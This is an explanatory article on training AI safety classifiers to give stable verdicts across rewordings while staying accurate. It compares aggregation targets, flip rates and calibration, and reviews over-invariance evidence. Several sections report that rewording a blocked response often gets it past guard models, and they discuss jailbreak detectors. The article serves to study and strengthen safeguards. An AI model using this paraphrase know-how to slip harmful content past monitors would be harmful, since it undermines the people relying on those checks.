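# Stability under rewording and accuracy in the training of safety classifiers

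## What safety classifiers do and how stability and accuracy are measured

A safety classifier, or guard model, is a program that labels text written to or by a large language model as safe or unsafe. Most current guard models are language models that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a narrower task. They run separately from the assistant, and *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that this lets an operator update, calibrate and monitor the safety layer without changing the assistant.

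People can phrase the same request or answer in many ways. A guard model's verdict should be correct, and it should stay the same when someone rewords the text without changing its meaning. Researchers disagree about whether training for stability reduces accuracy, and much of the disagreement concerns the training labels.

### Inputs, outputs and uses

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani et al., 2023) introduced what became one of the most widely used formats for open guard models. The input has four parts: a numbered list of violation categories with descriptions, an instruction to assess either the user's messages (prompts) or the assistant's messages (responses), the conversation itself, and the required output format. The output begins with "safe" or "unsafe". If it is "unsafe", a second line lists the violated categories. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and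 the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the prompt and "unsafe" for the response, followed by the code for criminal planning.

Behind the word stands a number. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual conversion into a probability, which keeps only the logits z of the two label tokens:

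p(safe) = exp(z_safe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe))

Logits of 2 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe" give 0.88. This number is the safety score, which runs from 0 (least safe) to 1 (safest). The verdict changes at the decision threshold, usually 0.5.

Operators use these verdicts in several ways. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes classifiers that run on every request to the company's language models Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If they flag a request, such as one about building malware, a less capable model may answer it instead. Anthropic acknowledges false positives and tells users that they can edit a blocked message and try again, so these classifiers will routinely receive several wordings of one request. According to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*, Claude also assesses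 conversations right after replying, across a large portion of its traffic. These assessments are used for offline review and don't block anything. A guard model can also supply the reward signal for training another language model, as in the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). Unstable verdicts would then add noise to that model's training.

### Labels and training targets

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to build a safety classifier. Developers write a policy, collect thousands of examples and label each one safe or unsafe under that policy. The classifier is not given the policy, so it must infer the boundary from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. Llama Guard is a partial exception because its input includes the category descriptions, but it was also trained on labeled examples. Meta's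 in-house red team (staff who probe systems for failures) annotated 13,997 prompts and responses, and Meta used three quarters of the data for fine-tuning.

Newer training sets are far larger, and people no longer write all the labels. The Qwen Team used more than 1.19 million samples and had several Qwen models vote on the label of each unannotated one. The mix of labels matters as well as their quality. In the team's preliminary experiments, doubling the proportion of safe examples moved some borderline test texts from unsafe to safe. (The same report later describes a model trained with extra safe examples as the stricter one, so the effect is better established than its direction.)

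OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as input each time they classify a text. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better than these models.

Labels can be hard or soft. Suppose five annotators read a response, and three call it unsafe while two call it safe. A hard label gives the example a single class, here "unsafe". A soft label keeps the proportions, 0.6 unsafe and 0.4 safe. The hard label would be the same if all five annotators had called the response unsafe, so a model trained on it gets no information about the disagreement.

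An aggregation rule turns several judgements into one label or number. *ToxicChat* (2023), a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, uses a strict majority vote, in which at least three annotators must agree on the label. The same rules can combine the verdicts of a judge panel, which is a group of language models, or a guard model's own scores. The choice of rule can change the result. For example, if three safety scores are 0.90, 0.45 and 0.40, two fall below the threshold for "safe", so a majority vote gives "unsafe". The median, 0.45, also gives "unsafe", but the mean, 0.58, gives "safe".

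The resulting number can serve as the training target, the value towards which training pushes the model's output. In ordinary supervised training, the target comes from a label. Consistency training instead rewards equal outputs on different wordings of the same content, and it can work without human labels. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) score every wording with the guard model, aggregate the scores into one target, and fine-tune the model to reduce the average absolute distance between each score and that target. Besides the mean and the median, they propose a skew-aware target, which takes a lower, middle or upper percentile of the scores depending on the direction of their skew. In the example above, it would take a low percentile because the single high score is the outlier.

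### Measuring stability

A paraphrase set consists of a text and rewordings meant to keep its meaning. Pinneri and Louizos build theirs by prompting a language model to rephrase a response and then asking a language model to discard any version whose meaning has changed. They report that one guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41. Both sentences decline to answer, but the second scores below the threshold. A label flip occurs when a paraphrase gets a different verdict from the original.

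The flip rate is the share of paraphrase sets that contain at least one label flip. A set with one flip counts the same as a set with nine. Larger sets tend to produce higher rates because they have more chances to include a flip. If every paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of flipping the label, about 5% of sets with one paraphrase would contain a flip, compared with about 40% of sets with ten. A comparison between two guard models is only fair when both are tested on the same sets.

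Pinneri and Louizos also report a binned flip rate for each of three groups of originals: confidently unsafe (scores up to 0.25), ambiguous (between 0.25 and 0.75) and confidently safe (0.75 and above). A flip from 0.95 is a more serious failure than a flip from 0.52, because the score has to fall by almost half the scale rather than change slightly. They found flips in all three bins for each of the six open guard models they tested.

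*Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) measures agreement instead of flips. It takes the share of paraphrases in each set that receive the most common answer and averages it over the dataset. A set in which nine of ten wordings agree scores 0.9 on this measure, while the flip rate would count it as flipped. Both measures compare a model's answers with each other, not with a correct answer.

### Measuring correctness

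Benchmark accuracy is the percentage of texts in a labelled test set for which the classifier's verdict matches the reference label, so 850 matches in 1,000 texts is an accuracy of 85%. Pinneri and Louizos measure it on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people labelled each response for safety.

Accuracy is an average over texts, so it can stay the same while individual verdicts change. If rewording turns ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong verdicts right, accuracy does not move. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general language models on factual and mathematical questions, with random sampling switched off so that only the wording could alter the answer. Paraphrasing typically shifted overall accuracy by between 0 and 5%, yet up to 47% of paraphrase sets contained conflicting answers. These figures do not carry over to guard models, because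 open questions allow more ways to differ than a two-way verdict does, but changes in a guard model's verdicts can cancel out in the same way.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a guard model gives 100 verdicts with 95% confidence, about 95 should be correct; if only 80 are, it is overconfident by 15 points. The standard summary is expected calibration error. To calculate it, researchers sort verdicts into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. Liu and colleagues computed it for nine guard models on public datasets. The lowest averages were 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence.

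A good ranking score does not guarantee good verdicts either. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard was the best tested model at ranking unsafe texts above safe ones across all thresholds, but it trailed a competitor in F1 on two prompt datasets. F1 is calculated from the verdicts at one fixed threshold and combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of alarms that are justified.

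### What arithmetic allows

These definitions do not force a trade-off between stability and accuracy. A classifier that returns "safe" for every input never flips, and it is 90% accurate on data that is 90% safe. If it also reports a constant safety score of 0.9, its calibration error on that data is zero. Such a classifier is still useless because it catches no unsafe text.

Data with so few unsafe texts is plausible, since *ToxicChat* reports a toxicity rate of 7.22% in real conversations. The constant classifier's accuracy equals the share of safe prompts in the test set. Based on the counts that Liu and colleagues list, it would score 87% on their ToxicChat test set (2,491 safe prompts and 362 unsafe ones), 45% on their BeaverTails sample (894 safe and 1,106 unsafe), and 0% on the HarmBench prompts, all 239 of which are unsafe.

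Language models show this kind of empty stability. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026) tested several of them on borderline cases, then repeated the question in neutral paraphrases. GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, looked nearly stable, but only because it gave almost every case the same label. When the researchers put the question in different templates, it became the least stable model in the test. Guard models can also develop this empty stability during training, and Pinneri and Louizos describe one averaging rule as producing models "robust in a trivial sense".

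A perfect classifier never flips either, provided that all members of a paraphrase set share the same correct label. A small edit can change the correct label. For example, "Mix these two cleaning products" and "Never mix these two cleaning products" differ by one word but may require opposite verdicts. A classifier that keeps the same verdict when the correct label changes makes an error called over-invariance.

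When a classifier is neither constant nor perfect, its accuracy limits its stability but does not determine it. Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, worked out the limits for test sets made of pairs. If a test set has *n* pairs and a model classifies *a* of the 2*n* texts correctly, the number of pairs with both texts correct lies between max(0, *a* − *n*) and *a*/2 rounded down. The upper limit holds because each fully correct pair uses up two correct answers. The lower limit holds because the model makes 2*n* − *a* errors and each can spoil at most one pair, so at least *n* − (2*n* − *a*) = *a* − *n* pairs are fully correct.

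Johnson and Marasović define consistency for contrast sets, where a small edit may change the right answer, and they call a pair consistent only if both answers are correct. The two prompts in a paraphrase pair share a correct label, so when there are only two possible verdicts, the pair flips exactly when one answer is right and the other is wrong. Suppose a classifier gives a correct answers across n pairs and gets both answers right in c of them. The remaining a − 2c correct answers each belong to a different flipped pair, so a − 2c pairs flip. With n = 100 and a = 150, accuracy is 75%, c lies between 50 and 75, and anywhere from 0 to 50 pairs flip.

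| Correct answers out of 200 | Accuracy | Fully correct pairs | Pairs that flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0 to 50 | 0 to 100 |
| 150 | 75% | 50 to 75 | 0 to 50 |
| 190 | 95% | 90 to 95 | 0 to 10 |

Very high accuracy keeps the flip rate low, but a classifier with a flip rate of zero can have any accuracy from 0 to 100%, because it can misclassify both wordings in a pair.

Johnson and Marasović compare a model's consistency with what it would be if its errors fell on texts at random. They consider one model with 130 correct answers and 45 fully correct pairs, and another with 150 and 55. If the pairs are treated as paraphrases, both models have 40 flips. The first model is at least as consistent as 93% of the possible ways of arranging the same number of errors, while the second is at least as consistent as only 37%. The same number of flips can therefore be a good result at one accuracy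 and a mediocre one at another. The calculation assumes that all texts are equally difficult, which they concede is untrue in practice. Two wordings of one text tend to be hard or easy together, so real paraphrase pairs should flip less often than the random baseline implies.

These limits apply only when accuracy and flips are counted on the same texts. Pinneri and Louizos, for example, count flips on paraphrased responses to prompts from the ToxiGen dataset but measure accuracy on BeaverTails. With two different datasets, the arithmetic rules out almost no combination of flips and accuracy. Only experiments can show how the two figures move together.

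Every flipped pair contains one right verdict and one wrong one. Training can remove the flip by correcting the wrong verdict, which raises accuracy, or by changing the right one, which lowers it. If a classifier gets 150 of 200 answers right and has 50 flipped pairs, removing every flip could raise its accuracy from 75% to 100% or lower it to 50%. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on the target towards which training pushes the verdicts on both wordings, and therefore on the labels or scores used to set that target. Researchers disagree about what happens to accuracy in practice when training lowers the flip rate, and about how that depends on the labels.

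## The case that a better aggregation rule removes the trade-off

In November 2025, Pinneri and Louizos of Qualcomm AI Research published the most direct case against a trade-off. They trained guard models, without human labels, to give similar scores to different wordings of the same response. They report that variability across paraphrases fell by about 58%, while accuracy on BeaverTails rose by about 2.5% on average.

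The outcome depended on the rule for combining the scores of a paraphrase set into a training target. Models trained on the mean or the median did worse on BeaverTails than before training. With the skew-aware target, accuracy rose in all six models tested. On this view, the apparent conflict between stability and accuracy comes from a poor aggregation rule, and a better rule removes it.

### How often rewording changed the verdict

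The six models come from three families, each in two sizes: Meta's Llama Guard 3 (1 and 8 billion parameters), IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 (2 and 8 billion) and Google's ShieldGemma (2 and 9 billion). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training. *Opir* (2026), a paper on another safety classifier, links the three families to their makers' general language models, Llama, Granite and Gemma respectively.

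The two refusals with scores of 0.98 and 0.41 are one example of the fragility that Pinneri and Louizos found. They also paired one refusal and 19 rewordings of it, some in odd styles such as pirate speech, with many prompts and scored the results with Llama Guard 3 8B. Every rewording had an average safety score of at least 0.959, but 12 of the 19 differed from the original by more than 0.9 on at least one prompt. "Hmm, let's talk about something else!" averaged 0.976 but differed from the original by as much as 0.99. A refusal is harmless almost regardless of what the user asked, so these low scores are errors rather than defensible disagreements about a difficult case.

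The main test used paraphrased responses to ToxiGen prompts. Paraphrasing flipped the guard model's verdict far more often when the model had judged the original unsafe. The table gives the flip rates before any extra training, with the originals split at the decision threshold of 0.5.

| Guard model | Flip rate, originals judged unsafe | Flip rate, originals judged safe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 79.5% | 1.3% |
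| Llama Guard 3 8B | 59.1% | 0.5% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 67.4% | 4.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 79.7% | 1.5% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 63.6% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 59.4% | 1.1% |

In every model, most responses judged unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same model judged safe, so someone who rewords a blocked text several times has a good chance of getting it through. The number of responses judged unsafe may be small, though. The larger Granite Guardian's rate was 79.66%, which is what you would get if 47 of 59 unsafe responses had a paraphrase judged safe.

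These rates also look high partly because they count a whole set as flipped if any paraphrase in it flips. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a pair-level flip rate, where a set with one flip among four paraphrases counts as 25% instead of 100%.

Two other studies help show how general the fragility is. In *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, Punjabi tested five classifiers, including versions of Granite Guardian, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, on 150 harmless prompts. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of harmless paraphrases. A high rejection rate does not by itself show instability, so Punjabi also ranked each original prompt's score among the scores of its paraphrases. If wording made no difference, every rank would be equally likely, but the ranks departed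 from this pattern for all five classifiers.

Punjabi then set a separate threshold for each prompt, based on the scores of its paraphrases. This reduced false alarms on harmless content to 11–23%, but detection on a set of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) fell from 36–100% to 10–42%. Pinneri and Louizos claim that retraining can avoid such a drop in detection.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, found much less sensitivity to wording. They tested 19 guards that decide whether an AI agent's next action, such as sending a payment, is safe. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and changed nothing else. As a control, they changed only the request's spacing, to measure how many verdicts flip through noise alone. For general-purpose models acting as guards, rewording raised the flip rate by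 at most 1.4 percentage points above this control. Four guards built specifically for agents were more sensitive, with average increases of 1.3 to 3.5 points.

These figures are compatible with the high rates in the table. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted individual verdicts rather than whole sets, and they reworded the context of a decision while leaving the judged action unchanged. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the text that the guard had to judge. Their finding is best read as a claim about response classifiers and may not hold for other kinds of guard.

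### Training on the model's own scores

The training method begins with sets of paraphrases, which a language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, checks for changes of meaning. Qwen makes mistakes, so some sets will still contain texts with different meanings. The guard model then scores every wording, and Pinneri and Louizos select sets for training partly by how much the scores vary.

On each of four passes through the training data, the guard model scores every set afresh, and a small update moves the scores towards a target computed from them. Each update changes the scores used to compute the next target, so the effect of a rule that leans slightly in one direction can grow during training.

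The method uses no human labels. It relies on the guard model's existing ability to judge safety and uses the agreement among wordings to decide which scores to change. This keeps costs low, because an operator needs only unlabelled responses and a way to paraphrase them. It also means that the training loss measures only agreement, so a model that gave every text the same score would reduce that loss to zero.

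Pinneri and Louizos use an L1 loss, which is the average absolute distance between the scores and the target. For n wordings with scores p₁ to pₙ and a target t, it is:

L = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

If a set has scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95 and the target is 0.30, the distances are 0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.65, and the L1 loss is their mean, 0.26. A common alternative squares each distance, which gives far more weight to the score of 0.95. Under the L1 loss, the size of the gradient on a score does not depend on its distance from the target, so one extreme wording has less influence on the update.

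They change the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. For a matrix W, LoRA learns two thin matrices, A and B, and uses W + (α/r)BA in place of W. The rank r sets how thin A and B are, and α scales the addition. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, LoRA at rank 1 trains 8,192 numbers, while full fine-tuning would adjust about 16.8 million.

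Pinneri and Louizos chose rank 1 for the larger models and rank 2 for the smaller ones, which is very low even for LoRA. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) used rank 16 and more than 384,000 training examples to turn a general 8-billion-parameter model into a guard model, Roblox Guard 1.0. The lower rank suits Pinneri and Louizos's more modest aim of adjusting the scores of models that already classify safety. All their experiments ran on a single GPU with at least 32 gigabytes of memory.

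### The skew-aware target

When the mean is the training target, a few unusual scores can pull it away from the rest. In the set above, three scores lie between 0.20 and 0.35 and two are at least 0.80. The mean is 0.52, just above the threshold, so training would push three wordings that the model had scored as unsafe towards a "safe" verdict. The skew-aware rule identifies which side the unusual scores are on and sets the target on the other side.

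It starts by converting each score p into a logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). This stretches the two ends of the scale, where scores from an overconfident model crowd together. A score of 0.50 becomes 0, while 0.90 becomes 2.20 and 0.99 becomes 4.60. The conversion keeps the order of the scores but changes the distances between them, which can reverse the apparent skew. If the quartiles of a set are 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99, the longer gap is below the median, but in logits the quartiles are 2.20, 3.18 and 4.60, and the longer gap is above it.

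The rule then computes Bowley skewness, a measure that the statistician Arthur Bowley introduced in 1901:

skewness = (Q₃ + Q₁ − 2Q₂) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

Q₁, Q₂ (the median) and Q₃ are the quartiles of the logits, the values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of them lie. The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the upper quartile is farther from the median than the lower quartile is, which suggests a tail of unusually high scores, and negative when the tail is on the lower side. Because the formula uses only the quartiles, raising the highest score in the example from 0.95 to 0.999 would not change the result.

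The direction of the skew determines the target:

- If the skew is positive, the target is the 25th percentile.
- If the skew is negative, the target is the 75th percentile.
- If the scores are roughly symmetric, the target is the 40th percentile, slightly below the median.

The set with scores of 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.80 and 0.95 has quartiles of 0.30, 0.35 and 0.80. Their logits are −0.85, −0.62 and 1.39, which gives a skewness of (1.39 − 0.85 + 1.24) / (1.39 + 0.85), or about 0.80. The rule therefore takes the 25th percentile, 0.30. The table compares this set with two others.

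| Scores in the set | Mean | Median | Skewness | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.52 (safe) | 0.35 (unsafe) | +0.80 | 0.30 (unsafe) |
| 0.05, 0.20, 0.65, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.48 (unsafe) | 0.65 (safe) | −0.80 | 0.70 (safe) |
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.50 (safe) | 0.50 (safe) | 0 | 0.46 (unsafe) |

Pinneri and Louizos's rule follows the main cluster of scores, whichever side of the threshold that cluster is on. They call their strategy conservative, which suggests a preference for "unsafe" when the evidence is mixed, but it is conservative by design only for roughly symmetric sets such as the third, where it takes a value below the median. In the second set, the target is more lenient than the mean or the median. The rule treats the scores of 0.05 and 0.20 as outliers and trains the model to score those two wordings near 0.70. If the response is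 harmful and the model recognised this in only those two wordings, training will remove the correct verdicts.

The median also follows the main cluster, and in the first two sets it gives the same verdict as the skew-aware target. A median target pulls the other scores towards the median and leaves the median itself unchanged. A mean target shifts the median towards the outliers. The skew-aware target shifts it away from them, because most of the scores lie between the target and the outliers. This difference can change the verdict when the main cluster is close to the threshold. For example, for scores of 0.45, 0.48, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.95, the median is 0.55 but the skew-aware target is 0.48.

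The rule can also be unstable on small sets. If the middle score in the first set were 0.75 instead of 0.35, the skewness would change from 0.80 to −0.74 and the target would rise from 0.30 to 0.80, while the mean would rise only from 0.52 to 0.60. A single paraphrase that the guard model misjudges can therefore determine whether training pushes all five scores toward a low target or a high one.

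### Mean, median and skew-aware targets compared

Pinneri and Louizos trained each of the six models with all three rules. Mean targets often gave the fewest flips, but they reduced accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that scores drifted upwards, so labels flipped less often because the models classified more texts as safe. The baseline flip rates make this plausible, since most originals judged unsafe had at least one paraphrase with a much higher score, which pulls the mean up.

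The F1 scores on BeaverTails show the same disadvantage.

| Guard model | Before training | Mean target | Median target | Skew-aware target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.7244 | 0.7162 | 0.7194 | 0.7365 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.7483 | 0.7466 | 0.7475 | 0.7563 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 0.7864 | 0.7787 | 0.7741 | 0.7802 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.8000 | 0.7954 | 0.7941 | 0.8103 |
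| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.6176 | 0.6175 | 0.6158 | 0.6149 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.6165 | 0.6146 | 0.6159 | 0.6179 |
| Average | 0.7155 | 0.7115 | 0.7111 | 0.7194 |

Both the mean and the median lowered F1 in all six models. The skew-aware target raised it in four and lowered it in the smaller Granite Guardian and the smaller ShieldGemma. This supports the claim that the aggregation rule matters, since the models, the paraphrases and the loss function were the same. But the differences are small. On average, the skew-aware target raised F1 by 0.4 points on a scale of 100, and the other two rules each lowered it by about 0.4.

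The median's result is also harder to explain than the mean's. The mean follows high outliers, so upward drift explains its losses. The median largely ignores them and still did slightly worse on average, so resisting outliers was not enough to protect accuracy. The skew-aware rule may have done better because it moves the whole set away from the outliers.

### Changes in each model

The next table gives the results for the skew-aware target. The arrows show binned flip rates before and after training. The accuracy figures are for BeaverTails.

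| Guard model | Flip rate, confidently unsafe | Flip rate, ambiguous | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0% → 7.3% | 76.9% → 46.3% | 68.35% | 71.58% | +3.23 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0% → 22.2% | 83.3% → 60.8% | 72.45% | 74.60% | +2.15 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7% → 9.0% | 48.6% → 36.2% | 80.10% | 80.47% | +0.37 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0% → 0.0% | 23.6% → 15.8% | 81.22% | 83.29% | +2.07 |
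| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1% → 3.0% | 51.4% → 16.2% | 47.75% | 48.99% | +1.24 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9% → 5.3% | 50.0% → 42.5% | 47.58% | 48.61% | +1.03 |

For every model, flip rates fell in both groups and accuracy rose. The average flip rate fell from 52% to 8% among confidently unsafe originals, and from 0.49% to 0.46% among confidently safe ones. Flips among the unsafe originals matter most for security, because they let a text that the model had firmly rejected pass when reworded.

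Pinneri and Louizos report accuracy changes as relative percentages. The average change for the three larger models is +2.75%, which is only about 1.8 percentage points because their accuracy before training averaged about 67%. In a test set of 1,000 texts, about 18 more verdicts would match the reference labels.

The headline reduction of about 58% in variability also needs careful interpretation. It matches the fall in the average of the three binned flip rates, from about 36% to 15%, and that average weights each group equally, however many originals it contains. When Pinneri and Louizos split the originals at 0.5 instead, the flip rate fell in all six models for originals judged unsafe but rose in five of the six for originals judged safe. For ShieldGemma 2B, the rate for safe originals rose from 0.8% to 3.6%.

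Whether training reduces the total number of flips depends on the mix of texts. Suppose that Llama Guard 3 1B labels 100 originals unsafe and 1,900 safe, both before and after training. Its reported rates would give about 104 flipped sets before training and 92 after. If it labeled only 40 unsafe and 1,960 safe, the total would rise from about 57 to 72. An operator whose traffic is almost entirely harmless could therefore see more flips after training, even though the model is much more stable on harmful texts.

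Training can also bring the scores of two wordings closer without making their verdicts agree. In one example, which used a style of speech absent from the training data, Llama Guard 3 8B scored an objection to flying the Mexican flag in the United States at 0.21 and a pirate-style version at 0.85. After training, the scores were 0.56 and 0.44, which narrowed the gap from 0.64 to 0.12 but still produced different verdicts. Another pair expressed the view that women avoid computer science because it is hard. Its two wordings were both judged safe before training, but their scores fell from 0.94 and 0.90 to 0.44 and 0.40, which changed both verdicts to unsafe.

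The second example fits a wider pattern in the accuracy figures. Accuracy (A) and F1 (F) together show how many correct verdicts a model gave in each class. Since F1 equals twice the correct positives divided by twice the correct positives plus all errors, the correct positives make up this share of all texts:

F(1 − A) / (2(1 − F))

For ShieldGemma 2B before training, the formula gives 42%, which leaves about 6% for correct verdicts in the other class. These figures make more sense if the positive class is "safe" and the model was passing almost everything. If the positive class were "unsafe", the model would have been flagging safe texts more often than unsafe ones.

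On that reading, all six models became stricter. They caught more harmful responses and wrongly rejected more harmless ones, and the first increase was larger. For Granite Guardian 3.1 8B, correct "unsafe" verdicts rose from 42.2% to 47.2% of all texts, while correct "safe" verdicts fell from 39.0% to 36.1%. For Llama Guard 3 8B, correct "unsafe" verdicts rose from 31.4% to 35.0%, and correct "safe" verdicts fell from 41.1% to 39.6%. The other four models changed in the same directions.

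This offers a simpler explanation of why the skew-aware target succeeded where the mean failed. Models that pass too many harmful responses gain accuracy on BeaverTails when their scores move down and lose it when their scores move up. Raising the threshold for "safe" might therefore achieve some of the gain without retraining. The gain might also shrink or disappear on data with a larger share of harmless texts. The experiment shows that stability on harmful texts and accuracy on BeaverTails can rise together, but it is weaker evidence that the aggregation rule made the models better at telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

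### Replication and related tests

An earlier workshop paper by Pinneri and Louizos, *When Meaning Doesn't Matter*, presented the paraphrase test without the training method. As of October 2026, they do not appear to have published a later version with new experiments, and no independent group appears to have repeated the training.

A related experiment on another kind of classifier was less encouraging. *Why Agent Caching Fails and How to Fix It* (2026) used a classifier that sorts requests to an assistant by their purpose. The researchers created three variants of each training example by swapping, deleting or repeating words, and penalised the classifier when it gave a variant a different prediction. On one dataset, accuracy went from 91.56% to 90.92% and consistency from 89.4% to 89.0%, but both changes were within chance variation. On a harder dataset, where accuracy was only about 22%,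 consistency fell from 66.5% to 58.8%.

The paper suggests that the extra penalty added nothing useful because the classifier's ordinary training already grouped examples of the same class together. The crude edits may also have introduced errors. The experiment does not test the skew-aware rule, because the classifier learned from labelled examples and the researchers did not aggregate scores into a shared target. It does show that a penalty for inconsistency can fail to improve even consistency, so the gains that Pinneri and Louizos report may depend on guard models that started out unusually inconsistent.

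## The case that stability under rewording costs accuracy

Pinneri and Louizos measured stability on paraphrases and accuracy on BeaverTails. Neither measure tests whether a guard model notices small edits that turn a harmless text into a harmful one, so a model could improve on both and still become worse at noticing them. This error, called over-invariance, is the main reason to expect that training for stability will reduce accuracy. A separate argument is that extra examples can lead a model to a worse solution when data are limited, even if every training label is correct. The accuracy losses that Pinneri and Louizos found with mean and median targets are consistent with either argument, though upward drift in the scores may explain some of them.

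Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers and from text tasks other than safety.

### How one word can reverse the correct verdict

Suppose that a guard model judges three responses to a question about a petrol generator. The scores are invented.

| Response | Correct verdict | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is safe to run the generator in the garage overnight." | Unsafe | 0.10 | 0.08 |
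| "You can leave the generator going in there while you sleep." | Unsafe | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| "It is not safe to run the generator in the garage overnight." | Safe | 0.85 | 0.30 |

Following the advice in the first response could cause fatal carbon monoxide poisoning. The second response rewords that advice, and the third reverses it by adding "not". Before training, the model wrongly passes the second response. Consistency training on the first two removes that label flip, but the model then rejects the third, which is a correct safety warning. A test made only of paraphrases would miss this new error and show a clear improvement.

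Training a safety classifier to score reworded responses alike could make it less accurate, because it can bring the scores together by relying more heavily on topic, which almost any rewording preserves. Topic also predicts the label fairly well if most training examples about, say, running generators indoors are unsafe. A classifier that relies on topic can therefore be stable and do well on a benchmark, but still mistake a warning about running generators indoors for advice to do it.

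A classifier that has learned to ignore small additions can also let harmful text through. "How do I reset the password on this email account?" is an ordinary question. Adding "It's my ex-wife's, and she mustn't find out" turns it into a request for help breaking into someone's account. The classifier may pass both versions.

### Evidence from handwritten digits

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied this problem in models that recognise handwritten digits. Researchers usually test such models with small changes that alter the model's answer even though people still see the same digit. Tramèr and colleagues looked instead for small changes that make people see a different digit but leave the model's answer the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

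The usual defences train a model to give the same answer for every image within a fixed distance of a training image. Suppose the nearest image of a different digit lies at distance 0.3, and a harmless variant of the original lies at 0.5. Any radius large enough to protect the harmless variant also requires the model to give the wrong answer for the different digit.

The conflict would disappear if distance were measured so that every image was closer to all images of the same digit than to any image of another digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task. The same conflict arises for the generator responses if distance means the number of changed words, because the warning is one word away from the dangerous advice and the paraphrase is much further away.

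To test real models, the researchers took a digit and found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. They copied parts of the difference between the two images into the original. They made 100 altered images for each type of change and edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The automatic method succeeded on 55% of images when it could change a few pixels by any amount. When it could change every pixel by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 37%, compared with 88% for editing by hand.

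An undefended model and five defended ones all scored 99% on untouched digits, but the defended models did worse on digits that had been altered enough for people to give them a new label. When the alterations changed a few pixels, the undefended model agreed with the new label 80% of the time, and the defended models agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. When every pixel could change by up to 0.4, the figures were 51% for the undefended model and 8% to 27% for the defended ones.

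The failure was worst in models with the strongest protection against harmless changes. One was mathematically proven to be at least 87% accurate under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered images, it matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the images edited by hand, it was right 12% of the time. The proof was sound, but it relied on the assumption that a change of that size never alters the correct answer.

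Over-invariance also spread beyond the changes used in training. A model trained to ignore changes of up to 0.2 was more likely than an undefended model to miss real changes of 0.3 or more. In paraphrase training, even if a perfect filter for changes of meaning ensured that every paraphrase kept its correct label, the model might still learn to ignore differences that the paraphrases never contained.

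Tramèr and colleagues reduced the problem by adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data, which made it harder for a model to rely on features that survive large changes. Models trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended model on the altered digits. The comparison with guard models is also limited, because paraphrase training uses a language model to check that texts are equivalent in meaning. This should exclude many changes in meaning that a fixed pixel distance would allow.

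### Fickle and obstinate errors in text

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the same conflict in language models. They call a model fickle if its answer changes when the correct label doesn't, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when the correct label changes. A classifier makes a fickle error when it labels true paraphrases differently, and over-invariance leads to obstinate errors.

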